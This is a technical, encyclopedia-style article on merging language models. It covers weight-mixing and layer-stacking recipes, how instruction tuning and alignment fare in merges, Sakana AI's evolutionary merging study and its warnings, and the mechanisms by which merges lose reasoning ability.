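# Instruction Tuning and Alignment of Merged Language Models

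## How models are merged, and what instruction tuning and alignment change

A merged model is a language model made by combining the weights or layers of two or more models, called its parents, usually without further training. A language model predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the prediction. A typical open model has several billion weights, arranged in a few dozen layers that process the text one after another.

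Merging blends or splices the parents' weights, including any changes from the instruction tuning and alignment that turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests and declines dangerous ones. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) warned in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* that their merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers and might state falsehoods, since the study included no instruction tuning or alignment. How widely that warning applies depends on how instruction tuning and alignment change a model, and on how each merging recipe then alters the result.

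People merge models mainly because merging needs no training data and none of the gradient computation that training uses to adjust weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the toolkit that most merging work uses. The toolkit loads only the pieces of each model that the current operation needs, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging seven-billion-parameter models took between 135 and 220 seconds on single graphics cards. Goddard and colleagues give another reason to merge, which is that aligning a model takes extensive human preference data that most teams cannot obtain. Merging with an already aligned model looks like a way around that.

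Merges are common among open models, though no exact count exists. Minut and colleagues estimate that they make up about 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which predicts a model's scores from its ancestry, used 2,934 leaderboard models with some recorded ancestry, of which roughly 60% were fine-tuned or merged versions of other models. In a smaller set of 143 models from the same study, 81 were merges. Such samples leave out the many models with no recorded ancestry. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) counts over 1.5 million models on Hugging Face and finds that fewer than 30% have a listed parent. It also finds that descendants of merged language models get about 30% more downloads than descendants of their unmerged siblings, so a fault in a merge can spread through the models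 built on it.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment training

Developers first pretrain a model by running an enormous body of text through the network and adjusting its weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the result as a map of the statistical distribution of language, bounded by the patterns in the training text. Dolma, one of the few pretraining collections open to inspection, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from a web crawl. A model with only this training is called a base model. It may hold many facts, but nothing in its training favours an answer to a question over any other plausible continuation.

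Instruction tuning is supervised training on examples of requests and good responses. It is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on narrower data. Alignment training usually follows. It often uses human or automated preferences between responses, and aims to make the model helpful and honest and to keep it from assisting harm. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* illustrates how the format of responses changes, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model would supply a name and continue the paragraph. The tuned model Tülu 3 405B replied with a complete statement that it was George W. Bush and added the dates of his two terms.

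Base, instruction-tuned and aligned models can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a user types, "How can I get onto my neighbour's wireless network without the password?" A base model might continue the text as a forum post, adding that the user has just moved in and has no connection yet, or it might list similar questions. An instruction-tuned model would treat the line as a request and give some steps. An aligned model would also treat it as a request, but would decline to help with breaking in and perhaps suggest asking the neighbour for a guest login. In practice, the categories overlap. Instruction-tuning data can contain refusals, and according to the RLHF Book lecture, base models have become more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected material.

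Tuning also ties good behaviour to a particular input format. Chat models expect a template, a set of markers that shows where the user's request begins and ends. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used different prompts for base and tuned models, because base models expect raw text and tend to degrade or copy boilerplate when they receive chat-style instructions. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) gave plain text without a template to an aligned Qwen 2.5 model and to its base, and the aligned model scored worse than the base at both translation and summarization. They think the missing template is the likely cause. When a base model is merged with a chat model, the two parents therefore expect different input, and a poor score can come from the prompt as well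 as from the weights.

### Recipes that mix weights

The simplest recipe is linear averaging. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the full lists of weights of two parents. The merged model takes, at every position,

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where the merge weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first parent contributes. Take a single position. The checkpoint from which both parents descend has 0.50 there, an instruction-tuned parent has 0.62, and a parent trained on mathematics has 0.46. With λ at one half the merged model gets 0.54.

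It is not obvious that this should work at all. Two networks trained separately can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging unit 7 of one with unit 7 of the other then blends unrelated features. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared starting checkpoint perhaps the most critical prerequisite, since fine-tuning from a common ancestor leaves the units in corresponding places and the weights close together. They give a bound for the midpoint of two parents, with ℓ for the loss, the error that training drives down:

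ℓ(θ_avg) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the parents. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage the bound allows. The bound covers average error, so it cannot be used to predict which ability will suffer. *Model Merging* (2026) states that merging arbitrary models is not feasible, so all 27 candidate parents in its experiments are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B.

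Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, is a variation on averaging for two parents. Straight-line averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions: the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either. SLERP follows an arc instead,

θ = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω]·θ₁ + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω]·θ₂

where Ω is the angle between the parents' weights and α runs from 0 to 1. Practitioners usually apply it layer by layer. For parents that have barely moved from a common ancestor the angle is small and the correction slight. At 10 degrees and α of one half, the two coefficients are both about 0.502, and the weight in the example comes out at 0.542 rather than 0.540.

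Task arithmetic works on changes instead of on whole weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, τ = θ_tuned − θ₀. One can then add several of them back to the common ancestor:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

In the example the two changes are +0.12 and −0.04, which sum to +0.08. With λ at 0.5 the result is 0.54, the same as the average; with λ at 1 it is 0.58. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing on held-out data. They also subtracted a task vector, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracting the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with only a small rise in prediction error on ordinary text. The experiment is an early sign that arithmetic can add and remove the kind of behaviour alignment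 deals with, and so perhaps that it can do this by accident.

Both recipes let opposed changes cancel, one form of what merging papers call interference. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a procedure against it. TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the steps run as follows:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (the top 20% by default) and reset the rest to zero.
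2. Elect a sign. At each position, add up what remains. The sign of the sum wins, so the direction with the greater total movement prevails, whatever the number of parents behind it.
3. Merge. Average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by λ and add the result to the ancestor.

If both changes in the example survive trimming, their sum is +0.08, so TIES selects the positive sign. It drops the change of −0.04, and the average of what is left is +0.12. With the default λ of 1, the merged weight is 0.62, the same as the instruction-tuned parent's, so the maths parent has no influence at this position. Trimming can reverse that, because TIES ranks each parent's changes only against that parent's other changes. If the instruction-tuned parent has many larger changes elsewhere, its +0.12 may fall outside its own top fifth while the maths parent's −0.04 stays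 inside, and the merged weight is then 0.46. TIES uses the size of a change as a proxy for its importance. Yadav and colleagues support this with a test on eleven task-specific models, in which keeping only the top 20% of changes gave results comparable to keeping all of them, but trimming can still remove a small change that matters a lot for one behaviour.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out the changes at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). The expected change stays what it was:

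(1 − p)·δ/(1 − p) + p·0 = δ

With p at 0.5, the +0.12 becomes either 0 or +0.24, and the −0.04 becomes either 0 or −0.08. Task arithmetic with λ at 0.5 then gives four equally likely values for the merged weight, 0.58, 0.62, 0.46 and 0.50, which average 0.54. A single weight may be far from its expected value, but a layer sums thousands of products of weights and inputs, so the errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes in tuned models without significant harm, and up to 99% at 70 billion parameters. Without the rescaling, results became noticeably worse once they had dropped 30 or 40%. DARE only prepares the task vectors, so another method, often TIES, has to combine them.

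The example exaggerates the size of the changes. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002, a sixtieth of the +0.12 used here. They conclude from this that such tuning mostly unlocks abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Continued pretraining on new text changes weights much more, by around 0.03, and DARE stops working with changes that large.

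Goddard and colleagues merged one pair of models in four ways, and the scores show how much the choice of method can matter. The pair was Meditron-7B, which is Llama 2 7B further pretrained on medical text, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. USMLE and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

| Model | USMLE | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (parent) | 35.90 | 35.45 | 46.37 |
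| Meditron-7B (parent) | 38.40 | 24.07 | 33.06 |
| Linear average | 39.10 | 36.65 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 36.91 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 32.27 | 45.03 |
| DARE with TIES | 36.37 | 27.56 | 41.17 |

The two plain interpolations beat both parents on all three tests. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge outperformed Meditron on the medical benchmarks, but their figures put DARE with TIES two points below Meditron on USMLE. This result is consistent with Yu and colleagues' warning about continued pretraining, which produced Meditron, though a single pair of models is not enough to confirm it. All three tests are multiple choice, so they measure knowledge and don't show whether any of these merges could follow an instruction.

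### Stacking layers

Layer stacking, or frankenmerging, copies whole layers from the parents and puts them in a new order without changing their weights. The weight in the running example therefore stays at 0.62 or 0.46, depending on which parent supplied its layer. In a simple version, Sumita and colleagues join layers 1 to i of an aligned model to layers i + 1 to L of its base, where both models have L layers, and try every value of i. Other stacks have more layers than either parent. Goddard and colleagues name Goliath-120b as a popular product of layer stacking, and note that the method was also the first step in building SOLAR-10.7B.

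Unlike weight mixing, stacking does not require the models to share a common ancestor. But a layer may receive input from a layer it was not trained with, and no general rule predicts which sequences of layers will work. Akiba and colleagues observed in 2024 that nearly everyone reused much the same stacking recipe because finding a new one took a lot of trial and error.

### What the parents have been through

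None of these formulas refers to instruction tuning or alignment. Whether a merged model has either depends first on its parents.

Merging two base models produces another base model. Song and Zheng describe a routine case in which developers average checkpoints from late in a single pretraining run to get a smoother result. Such a merge will continue text, perhaps very well, but it can't be expected to hold a conversation.

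Merging a base model with an instruction-tuned one dilutes the tuning. If the tuned model was made from that base model, their average is ½θ₀ + ½(θ₀ + τ), or θ₀ + ½τ, which is the base model plus half of the change that tuning made to its weights. The example weight would be 0.56. Only experiments can show how halving the change in weights affects behaviour. Sumita and colleagues studied a related question by combining layers from base and aligned versions of LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5, with about seven billion parameters, to recover some of the variety that alignment removes from a model's writing. As they took more layers from the aligned model, the variety of meaning among ten answers to one prompt generally moved from the base model's level towards the aligned model's, and in LLaMA 2 the quality of translations and summaries generally rose. So some effects of tuning can be partial. They did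 not measure refusals or factual accuracy, which may not behave the same way.

Many merges combine models tuned for different specialties. Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B, tuned to follow instructions, with WizardMath-13B and a model tuned on programming tasks, all derived from Llama 2. Each parent has already learned to respond to some kind of request, so the merge has to reconcile different versions of that behavior.

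The last combination, aligned with unaligned, is easy to produce without noticing. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) draws the models it merges from pools of twelve public checkpoints. The pool for Llama 3.2 3B contains a version with extra safety training and an "abliterated" one, from which someone has deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. A merge that includes both adds a change towards refusal to a change away from it. A base model is also unaligned, so the Sumita merges fit this combination as well as the earlier one.

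That same study calls Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a "base model", although Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions. In this literature, "base model" can mean either a model that has only been pretrained or the checkpoint from which the parents descend, whatever training it has had. "Common ancestor" is a clearer name for the second. The difference matters for every recipe built on task vectors. If the ancestor has only been pretrained, instruction tuning is one of the changes that the recipe scales, trims or drops. If the ancestor was already instruction-tuned, that tuning is part of θ₀, and the recipe affects it only where a specialist's later training altered it.

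"Untuned merge" is also ambiguous. It can mean a merge whose parents never had instruction tuning or alignment training, or a merge that received no training after the weights were combined. Most merges on public sites are untuned in the second sense, since avoiding further training is the main reason for making them, and many of those have thoroughly tuned parents. If no parent was tuned, merging is not the reason the model fails to follow instructions, and only later training can supply what is missing. If a merged model fails despite having tuned parents, the merge recipe may be the cause, and running the same prompts on the parents, in the right template, is the way to check.

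## What the evolutionary merging study found and warned about

Akiba and colleagues, of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, set out to make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese. Good Japanese models and good maths models existed, but no model was strong at both. According to the company's announcement (Sakana AI, 2024), the team first tried to merge such models by hand but failed to find a good recipe. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the settings. It scores a batch of candidates and derives the next batch from the best of them. The preprint appeared in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version with further experiments in January 2025.

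### How the search worked

The main merge uses DARE with TIES to combine three models derived from Mistral-7B-v0.1. Shisa Gamma 7B is a Japanese model, while WizardMath 7B v1.1 and Abel 7B 002 are English maths models. The search sets six numbers, a merge weight and a density for each model. Density is the share of a model's weight changes that the merge keeps. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable gain.

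An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes the six numbers. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored best:

1. Start with every setting at 0.5 and a standard deviation of one sixth.
2. Draw a batch of candidates. The batch size is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n settings, which comes to nine when n is six.
3. Build each merged model and have it answer 1,069 maths problems in Japanese.
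4. Move the distribution towards the most accurate candidates and draw again.
5. After 1,000 candidates, or about 111 batches, keep the most accurate one.

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in English whose test split contains 1,319 problems. The first 250 of these already had Japanese translations in a benchmark called MGSM, so Akiba and colleagues kept those for the final test and translated the other 1,069 for the search. They had tried GSM8K's training problems early on, but that did not work because open maths models had already trained on them. According to Sakana AI, the team ran the winning model on the 250 test problems only once.

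A separate search evolved layer stacks from pairs of models. It placed three copies of the pair's 64 layers end to end, in order, and selected which of the 192 slots to use. It also scaled the signal between layers that had not originally been adjacent, to reduce the mismatch. Akiba and colleagues started this search close to one intact parent because poor stacks output "complete nonsense" and wasted trials. They then made a hybrid by stacking layers from the finished weight merge with layers from Shisa Gamma.

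### The scores

The table shows accuracy on the 250 maths problems and the average over nine Japanese language tests. The last column shows results for one of those nine, JNLI, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Japanese maths | Suite average | JNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 | 42.7 |
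| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| Evolved weight merge | 52.0 | 70.5 | 65.7 |
| Evolved layer stack | 36.4 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Evolved hybrid | 55.2 | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| TIES, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 | not given |
| DARE with TIES, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 | not given |
| Layer stacking, no search | 0.0 | 16.1 | not given |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 | not given |

The merges without a search used settings from a widely read guide to merging. Merging the same three parent models with DARE and TIES gave 35.2% with those settings and 52.0% with the evolved ones. The hybrid solved only eight more of the 250 problems than the weight merge did, which could easily be chance.

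The evolved merge weights were similar for all three parents and summed to nearly 2, so the search amplified the parents' changes rather than averaging them. The search also kept a much larger share of Shisa Gamma's changes than of the others'. Akiba and colleagues think this is because the Japanese base model behind Shisa Gamma underwent continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. That fits Yu and colleagues' finding about DARE and continued pretraining, and the search apparently compensated by dropping fewer of Shisa Gamma's changes.

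For comparison, Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The best result was 43.2%, from WizardMath with LoRA. Fine-tuning often damaged the parents' other abilities, and full fine-tuning lowered Abel's suite average from 56.5 to 37.5. This is evidence that fine-tuning on a thousand narrow examples is a poor substitute for merging. The study didn't fine-tune the merged model, so it doesn't show what effect that would have.

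The same method worked on two 13-billion-parameter models derived from Llama 2, where the parents scored 13.2% and 8.0% and the weight merge scored 31.2%. It also worked fairly well when eight irrelevant models, including a biomedical one and several for other languages, were added as candidate parents. A slightly modified search reached 40.8% with them, compared with 50.0% without them.

Sakana AI concluded from the suite average that the weight merge could serve as a general-purpose Japanese model. Its average was 4.4 points higher than Shisa Gamma's, but one of the nine tests is Japanese maths, the skill the search had selected for. Without that test, the gain is about 2.5 points, mostly from two question-answering tests.

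### What the fitness score rewards

In an evolutionary search, the fitness score is the measure that decides which merges to keep. Here each answer x earned

s(x) = 1 if the last number in the answer is correct and the text is in Japanese, and 0 otherwise,

and a candidate's fitness was the average of s over the 1,069 problems. A language-identification program checked the second condition. Akiba and colleagues used the last number because the parents had learned different answer formats, so they could not rely on the merged model to put its answer in a fixed place. They report that the rule extracted the intended answer in almost all cases.

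The rule doesn't score the reasoning steps, so an answer could contradict itself halfway through and still earn full marks if it ended on the right number. This is probably uncommon, since the answer to a word problem is hard to guess, and searching for correct final numbers indirectly favours sound reasoning. But the weight merge got 48% of the test problems wrong, and the rule scores a small slip the same as gibberish. The search would therefore rank two candidates with equal accuracy equally, even if one's wrong answers were far more sensible than the other's.

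The requirement to answer in Japanese also affects how to read the scores. WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K in English but scored 18.4% on the Japanese problems. Part of that gap may come from correct solutions written in English. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, Akiba and colleagues found that the maths parent sometimes reasoned correctly in English and got no credit, and that merging fixed these cases by shifting the output towards Japanese. Answering in the user's language is a form of instruction following, so the search did select for one narrow instruction.

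The Japanese suite also tests maths, but with worked examples in the prompt. WizardMath scored 38.8% there, the weight merge 50.0% and the hybrid 40.0%. The weight merge's lead over the best parent falls from 22 points to about 11, and the hybrid's from 25 to about 1. The weight merge still looks like a real improvement in Japanese maths, though a smaller one than in the headline scores. Most of the hybrid's advantage seems to depend on the prompt.

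JNLI is the closest thing in the study to a separate test of logic, and all three evolved 7B merges did worse on it than Shisa Gamma. The weight merge's 65.7 lies between its parents' scores, as one might expect from a blend with two maths models that are weak on this test. The hybrid scored 50.3, below both of its components (65.7 and 72.1), so the stacking itself probably caused some of the drop. JNLI scores also fell in the 13-billion-parameter experiment, from 58.3 for the Japanese parent to 49.8 for the weight merge and 48.9 for the hybrid.

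The merges may have diluted an ability that Shisa Gamma gained from fine-tuning. In the full results, Shisa Gamma scored 72.1 on JNLI, while the Japanese base model it was fine-tuned from scored only 37.6. However, another instruction-tuned version of the same base scored just 40.7, so instruction tuning doesn't reliably add this skill. JNLI also tests judgements about two given sentences, not the ability to write a long, coherent answer.

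### What the warning claims

In their limitations paragraph, Akiba and colleagues report cases where a merged model's responses "lacked logical coherence". They add that the study did not include instruction fine-tuning or alignment, so the models could produce "outputs that may be factually flawed".

The researchers observed the incoherence, but the paper does not report how often it happened, which merges it affected, or whether the parents did better on the same prompts. It presents the incoherence as an example of limitations that a merge inherits from its parents, and mentions the missing tuning only in its remark about factual errors. So the paper does not claim that instruction tuning would have made the answers coherent.

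Two of the published examples show why the missing comparison with the parents matters. One problem describes three boxes measuring 5 by 6 by 4 inches, with walls an inch thick, and asks for their total inner volume. The walls take two inches off each dimension, so each box holds 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cubic inches and the answer is 72. The weight merge calculated a total outer volume of 360, subtracted "3 boxes × 1 inch × 3 faces", which is 9, and answered 351. The arithmetic is correct, although Akiba and colleagues call this an arithmetic error. The mistake is subtracting 9, which is not the volume of anything. Shisa Gamma and WizardMath also failed the Japanese version, with answers of 360 and 288. WizardMath solved the English original, so the merge had a parent with the necessary skill but could not use that skill in Japanese.

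The other example asks for the sum of the months and days of two Setsubun festivals, which fall on the day before the traditional start of spring. The weight merge worked out both dates and correctly answered 9. In this case the incoherent answer came from the unmerged parent, Shisa Gamma, which tried to add one date to the other and gave the result as 3 February 2023. The merge oddly ended its answer twice, first after the hash signs that mark answers in GSM8K and then with an English phrase that WizardMath also uses to finish. Both endings give the same number, so the repetition doesn't affect the score.

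Akiba and colleagues name factual error as a risk but don't measure it. On JAQKET, a quiz test in the Japanese suite, the weight merge scored 77.7 and Shisa Gamma 68.0, so there is no sign of a general loss of knowledge. But a quiz score doesn't measure how often a model adds false claims to a longer answer.

An example from the same study suggests that the concern was reasonable. Akiba and colleagues also merged Shisa Gamma with the language component of a model that answers questions about images. Given a photograph of the Atomic Bomb Dome in Hiroshima, the original image model described a nonexistent "Peace Tower" in Tokyo. The merged model named the building correctly and gave the right year for its World Heritage listing. But it also stated falsely that the bomb had hit the building directly and that no other damaged building survives. The bomb exploded about 600 metres above the ground,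 and other damaged buildings still stand. Akiba and colleagues present the merged model's answer as a success, and it is more accurate than the original model's.

The remark about missing tuning refers to training after the merge, since at least some of the parent models were already instruction-tuned. Akiba and colleagues explain that models such as Shisa Gamma usually go through continued pretraining and then instruction fine-tuning. WizardMath's paper has "Reinforced Evol-Instruct" in its title, which points to instruction data and reinforcement learning, and the Japanese parent in the 13-billion-parameter experiment has "instruct" in its name. Akiba and colleagues say less about Abel, but they note that open maths models had trained on GSM8K's problems. Sakana AI deliberately left out training after the merge; its announcement says that gradient-based training could improve the models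 further, but that the aim was to show how far one could get without it.

Alignment is less clear, because the study does not describe any safety training in the parent models and does not test harmful requests. Sakana AI also released a related merge, *EvoLLM-JP-A-v1-7B*, which replaces WizardMath with another maths model and has a more permissive licence. The sample code in its model card puts a request for a joke into a chat template, so the company expected the merge to behave like a chat model. The sample's system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's request, tells the model in Japanese that it is a helpful, unbiased and uncensored assistant. The card describes the model as an experimental prototype that is not for commercial use or mission-critical settings, which is much more cautious than the announcement.

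### Later evolutionary merging work

Much of the later research has tried to reduce the computation the search needs. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that the original search would take well over a month on one consumer graphics card. It takes this long because the fitness test has 1,000 candidates answer 1,069 problems each, which requires more than a million written solutions. *Model Merging* suggests that evolved merges are missing from public leaderboards because they require so much computation.

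*MERGE³* cuts the computation about fiftyfold by running each candidate on a small random sample, often just 20 problems, and predicting the rest. The prediction uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model m answers problem i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

where γₘ is a list of the model's abilities, αᵢ describes which abilities the problem needs and βᵢ is its difficulty. For a merged model, Mencattini and colleagues assume that γ is a weighted sum of the parents' abilities, and they use the sampled answers to estimate the weights. In the simpler of their two estimators, 20 sampled problems out of 1,319 count for 1.5% of the score and predictions make up the other 98.5%.

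The researchers acknowledge that interference can break this assumption, but defend it because they only care about merges that improve on their parents. The method did find merges that beat their parents by 10 to 20% on maths problems in several languages. However, it is weaker than the original search at detecting incoherence. If a fault affects one answer in fifty, a sample of 20 answers has a two-in-three chance of missing it.

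Mencattini and colleagues kept the Akiba study's scoring rule, which checks the last number and the language of each response. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, only to test how well their estimators predicted the scores of six existing merges. The experiment therefore does not show whether merging made the models more or less truthful.

Minut and colleagues repeated the Japanese maths experiment with a search set of 100 problems and the same scoring rule. Their merge reached 42%, while its best parent, Abel, scored 24%. Their library also lets users write their own fitness functions and optimise for several goals at once, such as maths accuracy and general fluency. A user could add a truthfulness test or safety data in the same way, but Minut and colleagues scored only maths answers in one demonstration and multiple-choice letters in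 the other.

Sakana AI's follow-up, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), changed how the search picks and combines models. The new method keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them, mixing their weights in one ratio up to a random point and in the reverse ratio after it. Models that solve the same problem split one point equally, so a model that solves problems the others can't is more likely to survive. The method also tends to pair a model with a partner that succeeds where it fails.

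They tested this on WizardMath 7B v1.0 and AgentEvol 7B, a model trained to act in simulated environments, both built on Llama 2. The merge scored 86.8 on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, close to AgentEvol's 88.9. On GSM8K it scored 40.2, compared with WizardMath's 74.2. Its average of 63.5 is well above the better parent's 47.6, even though it lost almost half of WizardMath's maths score. Abrantes and colleagues write that their method preserves abilities beyond those in the fitness function, but their evidence is an image generator that could still handle English after a search using only Japanese captions. They tested the merged language model only on the two tasks in its fitness function.

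None of these three follow-ups measures whether a merged model's explanations are coherent or reports training a model after merging it. Researchers are still developing the search, in papers such as *EvoGM* (2026) and *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026).

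## How combining weights damages reasoning and other abilities

A merged model can be worse than both of its parents, and sometimes worse than the common ancestor they were meant to improve on. Four mechanisms account for most of the damage. Three occur when a method mixes the parents' weights: opposed changes cancel, averaging dilutes changes that only one parent made, and large changes outweigh small ones. The fourth occurs in layer stacking, where a layer receives input unlike what it received during training.

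### What averaging does to a change

In the running example, instruction tuning changed a weight by +0.12 and maths training changed it by −0.04. Averaging these changes causes cancellation: the result is +0.04, which keeps only a third of the instruction-tuning change and none of the maths change.

Averaging can dilute a change even when the parents' changes don't conflict. If the maths parent's weight had stayed the same as the ancestor's, the average change would be +0.06, half the change from instruction tuning. Halving a change can remove an ability entirely, because a model picks its next token by scoring every candidate. Suppose a wrong token scored 2 points higher than the right one in the ancestor, and fine-tuning raised the right token's score by 3. The right token then leads by 1 point in the fine-tuned parent. If halving the weight changes also halves that gain, to 1.5, the wrong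 token leads by 0.5 in the merged model.

Large weight changes can also outweigh small ones. If one parent's weights typically changed by 0.12 and the other's by 0.02, averaging halves both changes, but the merged change still comes mostly from the first parent at almost every weight. Where the two changes have opposite signs, TIES drops the smaller one entirely.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure how much averaging removes. For two parents with changes a and b at some position, interference is

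½(a² + b²) − ((a + b)/2)² = ((a − b)/2)²

The first term is the parents' average squared change, and the second is the square of the merged change. For parent changes of +0.12 and −0.04, the difference is 0.0080 − 0.0016 = 0.0064, so averaging removes 80% of the average squared change. For changes of +0.12 and 0, it removes half. Lee and colleagues separate the part due to opposite signs from the rest, because a change found in only one parent may encode something only that parent learned.

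### Merges that fall below their ancestor

Lee and colleagues found merged models that performed far worse than their ancestor. Cancellation and dilution alone should do less harm than this, because if every change cancelled completely, the result would be the ancestor, with all its abilities. Their main case combines the maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which are not instruction-tuned. The benchmarks GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder maths) and HumanEval (short programs) require written answers, while ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande are multiple choice.

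| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 84.4 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 68.4 |
| Coding parent | 81.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 49.0 | 72.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 22.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| TIES | 67.2 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 53.4 | 71.0 |
| PRISM | 81.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 77.0 |

The ancestor, Qwen2.5-7B, scores 82.8 on GSM8K, so task arithmetic lost about 60 points that all three models had. This happened even with a cautious recipe, which shortened the longer task vector to match the other, averaged the two, and added only half the average to the ancestor. In a separate test, adding the full average reduced GSM8K to zero and raised perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) from 8.6 to about 460,000.

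The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts many weights together, and combining parts of two such adjustments disrupts computations that either full adjustment leaves intact. In a control experiment that supports this, Lee and colleagues shrank the merged change to 2.2% of its length, and the average score over six tests returned to 68.1, compared with 68.0 for the ancestor. This prevents the collapse by undoing nearly all of the merge. Their method, PRISM, keeps about 0.1% of the merged changes and shrinks those. It also avoids the collapse, but the merged model still scores far below the maths parent on MATH-500.

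The table also shows that scores fall much more on written reasoning than on multiple choice. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which keeps multiple-choice scores from falling far below chance. But errors also have more chances to spread in a worked solution. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, about 60% of solutions are right. At 95% per step, only 8% are. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept PRISM's selected changes but did not shrink them. Scores fell by 19.2 points on GSM8K and up to 28.6 on HumanEval, but by an average of only 1.4 on five multiple-choice tests. A merged model can therefore score well on a typical leaderboard and still fail at multi-step calculations.

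Across 22 merges from four model families, seven collapsed and fifteen stayed within a point of the ancestor or beat it. Conflicting signs did not predict which merges collapsed. The merge with the largest share of cancellation, made from eight of the team's own fine-tuned models, was harmless. A merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its instruction-tuned version involved almost no cancellation, yet the average score fell from 68.1 to 39.3.

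Lee and colleagues had more success with an estimate of the disturbance, c·√(I/K), where I is the average interference, K is the number of parents and c is the multiplier applied to the averaged change. It flagged five of the seven collapses and none of the harmless merges. They also made fourteen predictions before testing, and twelve were correct. The two misses were merges they had predicted would be safe but that collapsed. The total size of the parents' changes separated collapsed merges from harmless ones about as well as interference did, so the evidence that large changes are dangerous is stronger than the evidence that disagreement is. Consistent with this, adding the ordinary Instruct model as a third parent made the maths and coding merge harmless, probably because the recipe shortens every task vector to match the shortest.

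### Why a common ancestor helps, and when it stops helping

Merging theory explains successful averages by linear mode connectivity. As Song and Zheng define it, two models have this property if every mixture on the straight line between them has a loss no more than slightly above that of the worse model:

ℓ((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≤ max(ℓ(θ₁), ℓ(θ₂)) + ε, for every α from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two parent models' weights. Light fine-tuning leaves both parents in the same low-loss region as their shared ancestor, with their internal units still in matching order, so there is no barrier between them.

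*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) offers a proof that an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model from the same pretrained checkpoint can be mixed in any ratio with bounded loss. The proof relies only on their shared origin, which cannot be enough. The maths and coding models in the study by Lee and colleagues also share a pretrained checkpoint, but a SLERP merge halfway between them averaged 30.0 on the six tests, while the parents averaged 61.5 and 64.8. The Coder merge may be an even clearer case. Because its two parents nearly agree, their merge must lie about halfway between Qwen2.5-7B and Coder, at least in the weights that the study merges, so there seems to be a barrier even between a model and its own descendant.

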